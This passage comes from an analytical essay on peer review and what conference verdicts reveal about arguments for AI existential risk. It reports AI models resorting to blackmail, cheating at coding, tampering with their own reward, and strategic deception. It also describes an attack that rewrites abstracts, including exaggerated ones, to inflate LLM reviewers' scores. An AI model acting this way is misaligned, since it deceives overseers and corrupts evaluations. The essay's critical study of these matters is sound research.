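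When a committee rejects a paper as dull, it has not found a mistake in it, so the rejection doesn't show that the paper's argument is unsound. But acceptance also depends heavily on whether the paper happened to reach referees who liked it.

### Later and older evidence

Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, points out that the 2014 and 2021 trials are still the only direct measurements of how often two committees disagree at a large machine learning conference, and tries to estimate the same rate from ICLR's published scores. For 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025, he separated the part of the scores that reviewers shared from the part particular to each reviewer, then simulated pairs of committees. The pairs disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over the nine years. These estimates are probably too low. For the year of the 2021 experiment, his simulated committees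 of four split on 21.9% of papers, whereas the real ones at NeurIPS split on 26.6% once he left out the withdrawn papers. Still, there is little sign that growth ruined a process that used to work well, since reviewing was already this inconsistent when the conferences were small.

In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared what the two committees wrote about 298 papers from the 2021 experiment. They used a language model to split the reviews into nearly 24,000 separate comments. Only about a third of the comments had any counterpart in the other committee's reviews. They estimate that one referee raises about 6% of the points that an unlimited number of similar referees would raise. Many of those points must be trivial, so the figure doesn't mean that a referee misses 94% of what matters.

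When only one referee had raised a point, it reached the area chair's written decision about 6% of the time, against 57% for points that three or more had raised. Whether the point was correct made no difference. To assess correctness, Liu and colleagues used the language model to check criticisms against the paper, and it classified 18.2% of the concrete ones as refuted by the paper itself. That rate may be too high, because the model was given the final version, to which some authors had presumably added what the referee found missing. The finding about the area chairs is harder to explain away, and it suggests that a real error spotted by only one referee will usually be left out of the decision.

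In the early 1980s, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted published articles, under invented names, to the journals that had printed them. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026), which argues for replacing journals with an open archive, reports that only three of the 38 editors and referees noticed. Nine articles went on to review, and the journals rejected eight, mostly citing serious flaws in method. The sample was small, and some of the rejections may have been due to snobbery about the invented authors' unimpressive addresses.

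### Evidence that referees know something

The NeurIPS committees did better than chance, and larger studies suggest that referees' opinions are informative. David Card and Stefano DellaVigna (2020) examined almost 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals and found that more favorable referee recommendations strongly predicted more citations. They followed rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so their sample covered the full range of quality. That may be why they found a clear pattern while Cortes and Lawrence, who looked only at accepted papers, found none.

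Review panels also score grant proposals, and in 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha reported on more than 130,000 grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Among these funded projects, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after allowing for the applicant's earlier record. In 2016 Ferric Fang and two colleagues reanalyzed the same data, keeping only the grants that panels had placed in the best fifth, since few others now get funded. Within that group, the scores were poor predictors of what the research would produce.

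These results are consistent with each other, because referees can tell a weak proposal or paper from a strong one but cannot reliably rank the strong ones. When a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, its referees have to do a good deal of ranking among strong papers.

Review may also improve papers, regardless of how well it selects them. When Adrian Mulligan and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 researchers for a study published in 2013, around nine in ten said that review had improved their most recent published paper. This may overstate the benefit, because authors who have spent months on revisions have some reason to believe that the time was well spent, and people whose papers never appeared had no published paper to judge. Even so, nine in ten is a large share. Agreement between referees doesn't measure this benefit, since two referees who notice different faults are more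 useful to an author than two who notice the same one. Journals that send papers back for revision can make more use of these comments than conferences with a single round of review.

### Why citations are a poor stand-in for truth

The studies of economics journals, NIH grants and NeurIPS papers all use citations because nobody has a list of which papers were right. Citations measure how much other researchers used or noticed a paper, so a convenient piece of software can get thousands while a correct proof of something nobody needs gets few. Fame can also attract citations. Card and DellaVigna found that papers by widely published authors received more citations than the referees' reports predicted, which could mean either that referees were stricter with these authors or that their names drew readers. Acceptance by a good journal also brings readers, so a referee's approval can lead to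 some of the citations that are later taken as evidence that the referee was right.

Researchers also cite papers to attack them. If Hanna and Bender had attacked "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" in a scholarly article, they would have added one to its citation count. Citation counts are an even weaker measure of a forecast's quality, because a paper predicting that people will lose control of AI could be among the most cited in its field for decades before anyone found out whether it was true. The citation studies show that referees can partly predict what their colleagues will find worth discussing, which is a real skill but a different one from detecting a false premise.

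### Planted errors

Error detection is easier to test, because experimenters can put known mistakes into a manuscript. In a 2008 study at the medical journal *BMJ*, Sara Schroter and colleagues added nine major and five minor errors to each of three reports of randomised trials. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the 607 referees found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about predatory publishers, gives averages from 2.58 to 3.0 across the three papers. The referees had agreed to be in a study, so they may have been more careful than usual.

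Referees at a leading AI conference did much worse in a trial by Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025), a set of conference slides, describes how he and his colleagues wrote a paper and made three versions of it, each with one major error in a result presented as a key contribution. The errors were in the main text, which referees are supposed to read. The conference's referees produced 79 reviews, and Dudík reports that just one identified the flaw. Makkuni (2025), in *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*, writes that 54 referees made no comment on the faulty part and 19 thought it sound, which leaves a few unaccounted for. Shah warns against generalising, since all three versions came from a single paper. The trial therefore can't establish how often conference referees catch errors,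 but its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that acceptance certifies correctness.

Shah also gave the three versions to GPT-4. The model found one error every time, found another only when he directed it to the right part, and missed the third. Newer systems are better. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several language models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system that objected to every sentence would have scored 100.

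Litvak created all seven of the errors that no system caught by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. Conceptual arguments often have the same kind of flaw, because they rely on a premise that the author never states. AI tools may therefore help less with arguments about AI existential risk than you would expect from their overall scores, though seven deletions from psychology papers are weak evidence.

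### More papers, and reviews written by machines

The experiments with human committees took place before most of the recent growth in submissions. ICML received 6,538 in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, nearly four times as many. To keep up, it requires qualified authors to review other people's papers.

Many referees now get a language model to do some or all of the writing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, cite an analysis by Pangram, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text. The analysis classed 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated, 43% as entirely human, and the rest as somewhere in between. Such software makes mistakes, especially with text that a person wrote and a model polished. At ICML 2026, Pangram's detector classed 52.2% of reviews as human-written among referees who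 were barred from using language models, but fewer than a quarter of those referees admitted in a survey to using one. The actual extent of use could be anywhere between what the detector suggests and what the referees admitted.

The effect on decisions is less clear. Acceptance rates in the ICML trial were nearly equal (27.0% with the ban, 26.5% with limited help), but that doesn't show whether the conference accepted the right papers, and the trial did not measure how many errors each group missed. NeurIPS designed an experiment for 2026 that randomly assigns referees to work unaided, with a language model, or with a model and more structured guidance.

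*APRES* (2026), which presents an AI system for revising and evaluating papers, reports that committees of language models were significantly more consistent than the human committees of 2014 and 2021. But like the imaginary conference that counts references, a committee can be consistent without judging quality well. If one model reads every submission, its blind spots affect every author in the same way, and a rejected author can't hope for a different sort of referee next time. A consistent referee is also easier to manipulate, since an author can test drafts in private.

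Li and colleagues tested how easily a new abstract could raise a paper's scores from a language model reviewer. They took 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI systems, and changed only the abstract, which makes up about 3.5% of the text. Their program produced four new abstracts, had a language model review the paper with each one, kept the abstract with the best average score, and repeated this up to five times. It used three strategies: a faithful paraphrase, a fresh abstract written from a summary of the paper, and an abstract that exaggerated the results. They counted a success only if eight reviews of the altered paper gave significantly higher scores than eight reviews of the original.

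With the best of the three strategies, the attack worked on about 38% of the papers. It worked on more than half of those that the AI referee had originally rejected outright. Successful attacks raised the score by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. Soundness scores also rose, although the experiments and reasoning had not changed. Each attack cost about a dollar and took five minutes.

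Taking the best of three attempts makes chance successes more likely, but at a 5% threshold chance would produce successes on about 14% of papers at most, well short of 38%. A stronger objection is that both models were small and cheap, and no real conference lets a model decide alone. The most effective strategy also succeeded only 20% of the time with one model and 5% with the other on 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*, where the abstract is a smaller part of a longer text. Still, rewording has more scope to help a conceptual argument than one that rests on data. If referees hand conceptual papers to a language model, its verdict on their soundness may depend heavily on the abstract.

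### What one verdict should change

The 2021 table allows a rough estimate of how much a reader learns from a single decision. The estimate assumes that 22.7% of submissions deserve a place, that every committee has the same chance of recognising a deserving paper, and that committees make their mistakes independently. Under these assumptions, the only reasonable acceptance rates that fit the 99 papers both committees accepted are about 68% for deserving papers and 9% for the others. An acceptance would then raise the chance that a paper deserves its place from 23% to 68%, and a rejection would lower it to 9%.

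"Deserving" here means only that a paper has the qualities NeurIPS committees tend to like. Estimating what a verdict shows about soundness requires tests with planted errors. The *BMJ* referees found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors planted, or 29%. If three referees each have a 29% chance of noticing a given error, at least one will notice it 64% of the time (1 − 0.71³). This estimate is generous, because some errors are hard for any referee to notice.

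Suppose half of all submissions contain one such error. If the conference rejects every paper in which a referee finds the error, and accepts the most interesting 30% of the rest, it will accept 30% of the sound papers and about 11% of the flawed ones.

| Chance that the paper is sound | Referees find 29% of errors | Referees find 1 in 79 |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 50% | 50% |
| After one acceptance | 74% | 51% |
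| After one rejection | 44% | 50% |

Acceptance is some evidence that a paper is sound if the referees are as alert as those at the *BMJ*, but almost none if they are as inattentive as those in Shah's trial. Rejection is weak evidence against a paper in either case, because a selective conference also rejects most sound papers. Three rejections in a row, by separate committees with referees as alert as the *BMJ*'s, would lower the chance that the paper is sound only to about a third. A referee's report that identifies a mistake is much better evidence than the rejection that came with it, because a reader can check whether the referee was right.

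The same applies to papers that defend the risk case. ICLR accepted Richard Ngo and colleagues' paper on deceptive, power-seeking systems in 2024. Someone who had given the paper an even chance of being free of serious error could reasonably raise that to between 51% and 74% after learning of its acceptance, and would learn more from the reviews, which ICLR publishes. The detection rates used to calculate that range come from clinical trials and a single machine learning paper. None of these experimenters tested whether referees notice an ambiguous term or a missing premise in an argument about future AI systems, so we can only guess how often they would.

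## Whether conceptual and forward-looking arguments fit machine learning review

Defenders of the risk case can reply that even careful machine learning referees may be poorly placed to judge it. Referees learn to check experiments, proofs and comparisons with earlier methods, and conferences instruct them to do so, but the risk case offers few of these. A referee who followed the instructions perfectly might have nothing useful to say about whether a system with long-term goals would resist correction, and might reject a sound paper for lacking experiments that could not have settled the question. If so, the shortage of machine learning papers defending the risk case is mostly a result of how the venues work, and is weak evidence against the arguments.

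### What conferences ask referees to check

ICML gave its 2026 referees instructions that largely fit this description. To judge whether a paper has supported its claims, they may need to verify proofs and check that the experiments test the hypotheses and that the empirical claims follow from the results. A "strong accept" calls for "strong evaluation, reproducibility, and resources", and ICML's examples of reasons to reject include weak evaluation and inadequate reproducibility. An argument made of definitions and inferences has no results to reproduce. A patient referee could treat these requirements as irrelevant, but a hurried or hostile one could cite them as grounds for rejection.

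ICML's instructions leave some room for conceptual arguments, because they mention theory and experiments only as examples of support. NeurIPS left more room in 2026, when it let authors assign their paper to one of five types and told referees to adjust their standards accordingly. Referees should not penalise a theory paper for lacking experiments, although "theory" here means proofs. The type closest to the risk case is "Concept & Feasibility", for ideas too big to validate in a single paper, which authors may support with "some combination of empirical, analytical, and conceptual arguments". Referees could still fairly reject a correct defence of premise 3, the claim that systems with long-term goals would have reason to gain power, as unoriginal. NeurIPS requires highly novel ideas in this category, and instrumental convergence, the idea behind premise 3, is well over a decade old.

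Authors can also turn a conceptual claim into a narrower theorem, which referees know how to check. At NeurIPS in 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in mathematical models with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to keep many options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. The theorem is about optimal behaviour in a simplified model, but premise 3 is about systems that developers will actually train, which may be far from optimal.

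ICLR accepted the paper by Ngo and colleagues, which is a largely conceptual defence of the risk case, so such arguments can pass machine learning review even though they fit it imperfectly.

### How benchmarks became the standard

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score competing systems. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, a 2023 study, reports interviews with language processing researchers about how their field worked before benchmarks took over. They described a small field in which "everybody knew each other", American military funders asked for no deliverables, and people judged demonstrations by eye. One interviewee described the old performance metric as "Oh my God it does that?" Many interviewees dated the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when the field was growing quickly, and some thought researchers had come to rely on scores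 because they could no longer keep track of progress through their social network.

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace the same change across AI research and blame it for narrowing the field's methods. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers 1956 to 2021, contrasts benchmarks with "organic" evaluation, such as peer review and citation, where agreement emerges slowly and people weigh several virtues at once. Organic evaluation was weak in AI to begin with. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, then made it harder because such opaque systems were hard to judge by reasoning about them. Large networks also did very well on accuracy, which benchmarks rewarded.

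The emphasis on benchmark performance affects what researchers submit as well as what referees accept. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Koch and Peterson's view that if only record accuracy earns prestigious publications, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports an analysis of 100 highly cited machine learning papers, 87% of which treated performance as a value. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), a position paper by Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez accepted by ICML, complains that the field judges work "by benchmark numbers or formal guarantees in idealized settings". *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes benchmarks as gatekeeping mechanisms that favour some kinds of research and marginalise others.

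None of this proves that referees turn away sound conceptual papers. To show that, someone would have to compare acceptance rates for conceptual and experimental papers of equal quality, which is difficult when people disagree so much about which conceptual papers are good. Referees also have some reason to distrust an argument that comes with no measurements, since their field advanced so far by measuring things. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* admits that publishing the test data broke the rules of statistics, since researchers could tune their systems to it, but says of benchmarks that "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did".

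### What a referee could check in each premise

The case for AI existential risk has four premises, and a competent referee could assess a good deal of each. People who argue that the case doesn't fit machine learning review treat it as a single claim.

| Premise | What a referee could check now | What no referee could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers will build systems that are more capable than people and pursue long-term goals | Whether "more capable" has a clear meaning, and whether the data fit the claimed trend | Whether such systems will arrive |
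| 2. Training does not reliably produce the intended goals | Whether the experiments measure goals or something easier to measure | Whether later training methods will have the same fault |
| 3. Such systems would have reason to gain power and resist correction | Whether the conclusion follows, and whether there are counterexamples | Whether real systems will have goals of the kind the argument assumes |
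| 4. They could succeed | Whether the analogies hold, and whether the author has answered known objections | Whether human defences would fail |

On premise 1, a referee can examine how a forecaster got from past data to a prediction. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, an ICML 2026 position paper by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, re-examines data from the research organisation METR. METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It had described this "time horizon" as growing exponentially since 2019. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the same data and found that growth had already started to slow. The first half of an S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential, so a referee could legitimately ask either side why the other's curve was wrong.

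Ge and colleagues' argument for slower progress looked much weaker within months of its acceptance. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is hard to reconcile with a slowdown. The referees could not have known this. Ge and colleagues had said they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are, and they may still be right about that.

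Premises 3 and 4 contain terms that a referee could ask an author to define. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that writers who warn about losing control of AI often fail to explain what control is or what people would lose. Swoboda and colleagues find that people on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. They propose to reserve "existential risk" mainly for human extinction. By that definition, the four premises don't establish an existential risk, because people could permanently lose control of their future and still be alive. A referee would be right to make the author either add a premise about extinction or use the broader definition.

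A referee should also ask which version of the argument the paper defends. The version that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct relies on runaway self-improvement, which the four premises do not mention. An objection to runaway self-improvement, such as David Thorstad's, therefore seriously weakens their version but has much less force against the four-premise version.

Unstated premises seem to be very common. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% depended on at least one premise the speaker left unsaid. Speakers stated about 95% of their forecasts but left implicit about a third of their causal claims and 40% of their definitions.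 People presumably leave out more when they talk than when they write. A language model also had to infer the unstated premises, though two human coders checked a sample of thirty speakers. Even if the figure for papers is half as high, a referee who only asked for the missing premises would be useful.

The same study suggests a limit to that help. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about current facts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the present state of the technology and both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about matters such as how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. A referee can make each of them state his view more exactly, but refereeing alone would not show who is right.

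### The charge that the case is unfalsifiable

Some critics think the lack of a decisive test disqualifies the argument. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the technology investor Marc Andreessen called the fear unscientific and asked what the testable hypothesis was and what would refute it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) develops the charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and they begin by acknowledging critics who say their work will destroy the world.

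Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes risky predictions about existing AI systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand to see a hostile superintelligence first. In the main chapter on misaligned goals in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, they found a dialogue between two aliens, a series of vignettes about an imaginary company, and "effectively zero empirical research". The book's online appendix does list real misbehaviour, such as a model that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated at coding. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail and cheat, so these cases suggest human-like motives rather than the alien ones that Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

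An undated forecast is hard to refute. If someone predicts that developers will build a dangerous system and ten years pass without one, the forecaster can always say that it is still coming. Adding a date fixes this, though the wait may be long. Dung's claim that AI will disempower humanity by 2100 is falsifiable, but only once 2100 has passed. Optimistic forecasts can also be hard to test. A catastrophe could refute the forecast that people will keep control of AI indefinitely, but no number of years without one could conclusively confirm it.

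The more serious accusation is that Yudkowsky and Soares accept evidence only when it suits them. They say that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of a model's motives, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in home-made cookies plans to poison the office. Suppose tests of current models have a 30% chance of turning up blackmail if training tends to produce dangerous goals, and a 10% chance if good behaviour is easy to train. Finding blackmail then triples the odds that training tends to produce dangerous goals, while finding none multiplies them by 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore consistently treat misbehaviour as strong evidence and good behaviour as weak evidence. But good behaviour still counts for something, and a referee could have made them say how much.

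Barnett and colleagues are also inconsistent. They say that people rarely catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, "as Y&S's theory would most naturally predict". If ordinary experience counts against the theory, the theory is open to evidence, and their complaint is about how its defenders have responded. One commenter on the essay also thought the word "alien" was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. That seems right, since premise 3 applies equally to familiar and strange goals.

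The charge is strongest against the claim that developers will get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a period when AI is too weak to kill us and a period when it could, and they hold that a method that worked in the first period has to work the first time it is used in the second. If so, no success in the first period would refute them. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a long continuum between the two. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, because nobody could easily shut it down, yet it can't take over the world. AI systems at that stage would give people a chance to notice and correct problems. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a system in the middle might behave well only because it can't yet win. They would then need to say what they expect to see along the way that both sides could test, such as whether attempts to evade control should become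 more common as models become more capable.

Another commenter wrote that it is silly to answer a logical argument about the future with "there's no empirical evidence". This is partly right, because the reasoning behind premise 3 needs no experiment. But logic can't establish that real systems will have the long-term goals that reasoning assumes.

A critic can also assess a claim before anyone tests it, as Barnett and colleagues do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which produced creatures with tastes that nobody would have predicted. Barnett and colleagues object that selection can adjust only the genome, which holds nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, adjusts every parameter of the network directly. This is a good objection even though they offer no experiment to support it.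 A referee might respond that fine control over a network's parameters does not by itself give control over its goals, since training usually rewards behaviour and quite different goals can produce the same behaviour. Both points advance the argument before any superintelligence exists.

### What one experimental finding supports

Experiments do bear on parts of the case. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 of them in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. One finding they discuss is about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the developers wanted. Models that had learned to game simple tasks sometimes tampered directly with their own reward, and standard countermeasures did not stop it. The tampering was rare, and nobody has confirmed that it emerges under natural conditions.

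The finding supports premise 2, because the developers did not intend to teach tampering and the models generalised to it from milder misbehaviour. It gives no reason to think that anyone will build systems more capable than people (premise 1) or that such systems could defeat human defences (premise 4). It bears only slightly on premise 3. A model that alters its score in a test has not tried to acquire money or prevent its own shutdown, and linking the two kinds of behaviour requires a further argument, like the one Cohen and colleagues made in 2022. A referee in any field should notice that someone who cites this experiment as proof that AI will take over has skipped three premises.

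Uuk and colleagues looked for evidence of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including self-preservation, strategic deception and the ability to copy oneself without help. For each study, three of them separately judged whether the experiment measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the property's full range, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote. They rated the overall strength of the evidence "weakly plausible", which is not an estimate of probability. No study met their standard for good evidence that a dangerous property was present, and none did well on whether its results would hold in the real world. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. The balance of evidence was negative for situational awareness, which is roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and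 what situation it is in.

The survey adds that the theoretical arguments "are not disconfirmed", because current tests have gaps and the danger may appear only in more capable systems. This is fair for tests of models from mid-2025 or earlier, but it also means that no result in the survey could have counted for much against the theory. That resembles the pattern Barnett and colleagues describe, though the survey does better in two ways. It graded one property as implausible, even though its first two authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks. It also explains that better evidence may never come, because researchers might have to let a model try to escape into the real world to show convincingly that it would.

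Some people who take the risk seriously acknowledge how far the evidence falls short. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the assessment of loss-of-control risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". It recommends tracking abilities that would precede loss of control, such as self-replication and resisting shutdown. Referees could check studies of these abilities by the ordinary standards of a machine learning conference.

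### Fields that referee without experiments

Even if machine learning referees could not usefully assess conceptual arguments, referees in other fields could. Mathematics referees try to check proofs line by line. Referees in economic theory ask whether a result follows from its assumptions and survives small changes to them. Philosophy referees look for ambiguous terms, invalid steps and objections that the author has ignored. None of these referees expects a comparison with a baseline. Swoboda and colleagues take the same approach when they write out an argument's premises and test it for validity and soundness, and philosophy journals have already published defences of the risk case. A poor fit with NeurIPS or ICML is therefore a reason to submit elsewhere, and defenders who want to exempt the argument from peer review altogether need a different reason.

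These precedents fit some premises better than others. Economic theorists mostly prove conditional claims, such as that if agents have certain preferences, they will act in a certain way. Premise 3 has the same form. Premises 1 and 4 are forecasts, so a closer model is the refereeing of population or climate projections, where referees examine the data and assumptions but can't yet check the outcome.

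Referees are also more likely to agree in mathematics than in philosophy. Mathematicians who have studied the same proof usually agree on whether it works. Philosophers can agree that an argument is valid and still dispute its premises for centuries, so whether a philosophy journal accepts a paper may depend on the choice of referee at least as much as it does at NeurIPS. A defender could argue that this makes philosophical refereeing too erratic to be worth much. But that objection is about reliability, and it would apply to every philosophy paper, not only those about AI.

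### Position papers at ICML and NeurIPS

Machine learning conferences have also made room for arguments. ICML opened a track for position papers in 2024. *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* (Wagstaff, 2023) invited arguments about how people should research and use machine learning. *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Rudin, 2025) announced a similar track at NeurIPS a year later. These tracks matter more now that arXiv's computer science section asks that position papers pass peer review first.

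ICML's referees use a separate form for position papers. They score each paper on its support for its position, the importance of that position, clarity, treatment of related work and likelihood of starting a useful discussion. ICML tells them not to comment on whether they agree. Each paper must describe and answer at least one credible opposing view. Many popular arguments for AI existential risk, and many against it, would not meet this requirement. NeurIPS encourages authors to address opposing views but does not require it. It accepts methods from any discipline and gives a warning relevant to arguments about AI risk, that the urgency of a position "does not justify a lack of rigorous argument in its favour".

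ICML also requires a position to be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives". A strict reading of "falsifiable" would exclude most of the track, because position papers argue about what people should do, and no observation can falsify such a claim. ICML evidently takes the word to mean open to refutation by argument. In 2026 it accepted Vacslav Glukhov's paper on whether a trained model has an identity. It also accepted one in which Tushita Jha, Rory Švarc and Mateusz Bagiński distinguish three meanings of "AI alignment" and argue that work which advances one can set back another. Both are conceptual arguments, and the second is about ideas on which the risk case depends. At least one of the main machine learning conferences therefore now accepts such work.

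*Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Gorman, 2025) reports 657 submissions, of which 496 reached full consideration. NeurIPS accepted 40 of those, or about 8%, compared with nearly 25% in the main track. The chairs said they wanted to give a few papers more attention, and they rejected some with high scores, including some they thought too specialised for a broad discussion. Rejection from the track is therefore weak evidence that a paper is unsound. If half of the 496 papers were sound and the chairs accepted only sound ones, 208 of the 456 rejected papers, or 46%, would also have been sound.

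The chairs acknowledged that in the first year referees were unsure what the conference expected of them and about 35% were unresponsive, so the organisers had to find emergency replacements and announced decisions late. Authors could not discuss the reviews with their referees, because the chairs had replaced the usual replies with a survey. NeurIPS (2026) restored the discussion for the second year and promised to put more weight on how well a paper is argued and less on whether it will prompt discussion. It conceded that "standards for quality and track boundaries are still forming".

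Submissions rose to 969 in 2026. NeurIPS (2026) ran them through Pangram's detector and found that 273, or 28.2%, received its maximum score, which indicates substantial use of AI throughout the paper. Among papers accepted at ICLR that year, the figure was about 1%. The comparison is unfair because the ICLR papers had passed review and the NeurIPS submissions had not, but the gap is very large. People can generate a fluent opinion with a language model almost effortlessly, but someone still has to run an experiment. If referees become more suspicious of papers without data, that will also hurt people who write careful conceptual work.

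### Who counts as a peer

Peer review requires an editor to find the author's peers, and it is not obvious who they are for the four-premise argument. Whether developers will build very capable agents depends on both machine learning and the economics of investment. Machine learning researchers are the natural referees for the premise about training. Philosophers and decision theorists know most about what follows from having a goal. Whether an AI system could overcome human defences is largely a question for specialists in computer security, biological weapons and politics.

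ICML requires its area chairs to know several major areas of machine learning. That suits nearly everything they handle, but it is little help with the third and fourth premises. NeurIPS lets people who submit position papers name the disciplines they draw on, so that it can choose referees accordingly. But it has also decided to recruit referees for 2026 from a pool shared with its other tracks, because people had complained of a bias against technical topics in 2025. It acknowledged that the earlier referees might have been "skewed towards certain kinds of expertise". The change should help people who write about training methods, but it may well make it harder to find a referee who can spot a bad argument about the balance between attack and defence in computer security.

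In a paper that spans four fields, only one referee will be equipped to see many of the serious errors. At the detection rate found in the planted-error trials at the *BMJ*, three referees would have a 64% chance of catching a given error between them. If only one has the relevant training and the other two notice nothing, the chance drops to 29%. Even if that referee catches the error, doing so may have no effect, since area chairs seldom take up a point that only one referee has raised.

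Choosing referees who specialise in AI risk, as the Alignment Journal tries to do, would solve part of the problem. Critics would object that people who have built careers on the risk are unlikely to reject the premises of the arguments for it. Defenders can say the same about referees whose careers depend on building more capable systems. An editor could pick one referee of each kind, but the evidence from Koçak and colleagues suggests that the two would probably disagree about forecasts and causes. Neither has a track record of judging these correctly for superhuman machines.

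Authors can avoid some of this by dividing the argument and sending each premise to the field that knows it best. Each part would then get competent referees, but nobody would check whether the parts fit together. Suppose one paper shows experimentally that models acquire unintended "goals", meaning that they pursue a high score within a single task. Another proves that systems with "goals" will resist being switched off, but uses the word to mean aims that last for years. Both papers could be correct and carefully refereed, yet the conclusion people draw from combining them would not follow, because "goals" means something different in each.

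## Whether peer review blocks unorthodox claims

Competent referees have usually accepted their field's assumptions, so an author who disputes those assumptions needs the approval of people who hold them. Defenders of the case for AI existential risk can call this gatekeeping and blame it for the small number of machine learning papers that argue for their view, even if every referee is honest.

### How honest referees can be conservative

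The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that members of a scientific community share a paradigm, a set of beliefs and methods that determines which questions are worth asking and what an answer would look like. A referee who has worked within one for twenty years may sincerely judge a paper from outside it to be pointless. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012) gives another reason unorthodox work may fare badly in review. An unfamiliar idea has few established results around it, so even a fair referee is less sure that it will work.

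Reviewers seem to give doubts of this kind a lot of weight. In *Peer review: Risk and risk tolerance*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) gave reviewers mock comments on grant proposals and varied the risks and weaknesses described. A proposal's risks predicted the reviewers' scores more strongly than its strengths did. A referee may also dislike an idea that would make their own work less important, perhaps without noticing the motive.

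The way editors combine reports can make this worse. Suppose a journal sends each paper to three referees and accepts it only if all of them like it. If each referee has an 80% chance of liking a solid but ordinary paper and a 60% chance of liking a controversial one, the ordinary paper has a 51% chance of acceptance and the controversial one 22%. If two favourable reports were enough, those chances would rise to 90% and 65%.

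Funding agencies usually average reviewers' scores. According to *Choose Your Moments*, this works against novel ideas, which are less likely to get high marks from everyone. In the experiment it reports, active biomedical researchers preferred to fund proposals on which reviewers disagreed more, and this preference was strongest among those who knew the subject best. Averaging may therefore produce more cautious funding decisions than the researchers who take part would make themselves.

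An author whose paper is rejected because of one hostile referee can submit it elsewhere, and because committees disagree so often, the next one may well be more favorable. Resubmitting helps only if the objection was particular to that referee. If everyone in the field shares the assumption that the paper disputes, resubmitting takes more time and leads to the same rejection.

Many unorthodox papers probably never reach a referee. Boudreau and colleagues cite a 1990 finding that between 33% and 48% of natural scientists stopped working on an idea after a funder first turned it down. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) cite a survey of Fast Grants recipients, 78% of whom said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them. Some may have exaggerated, since saying this did not commit them to doing it.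 But ideas that scientists drop early do not appear in any list of rejected papers, so even a complete list would understate how much work refereeing discourages.

### Studies in which novelty or risk cost applicants

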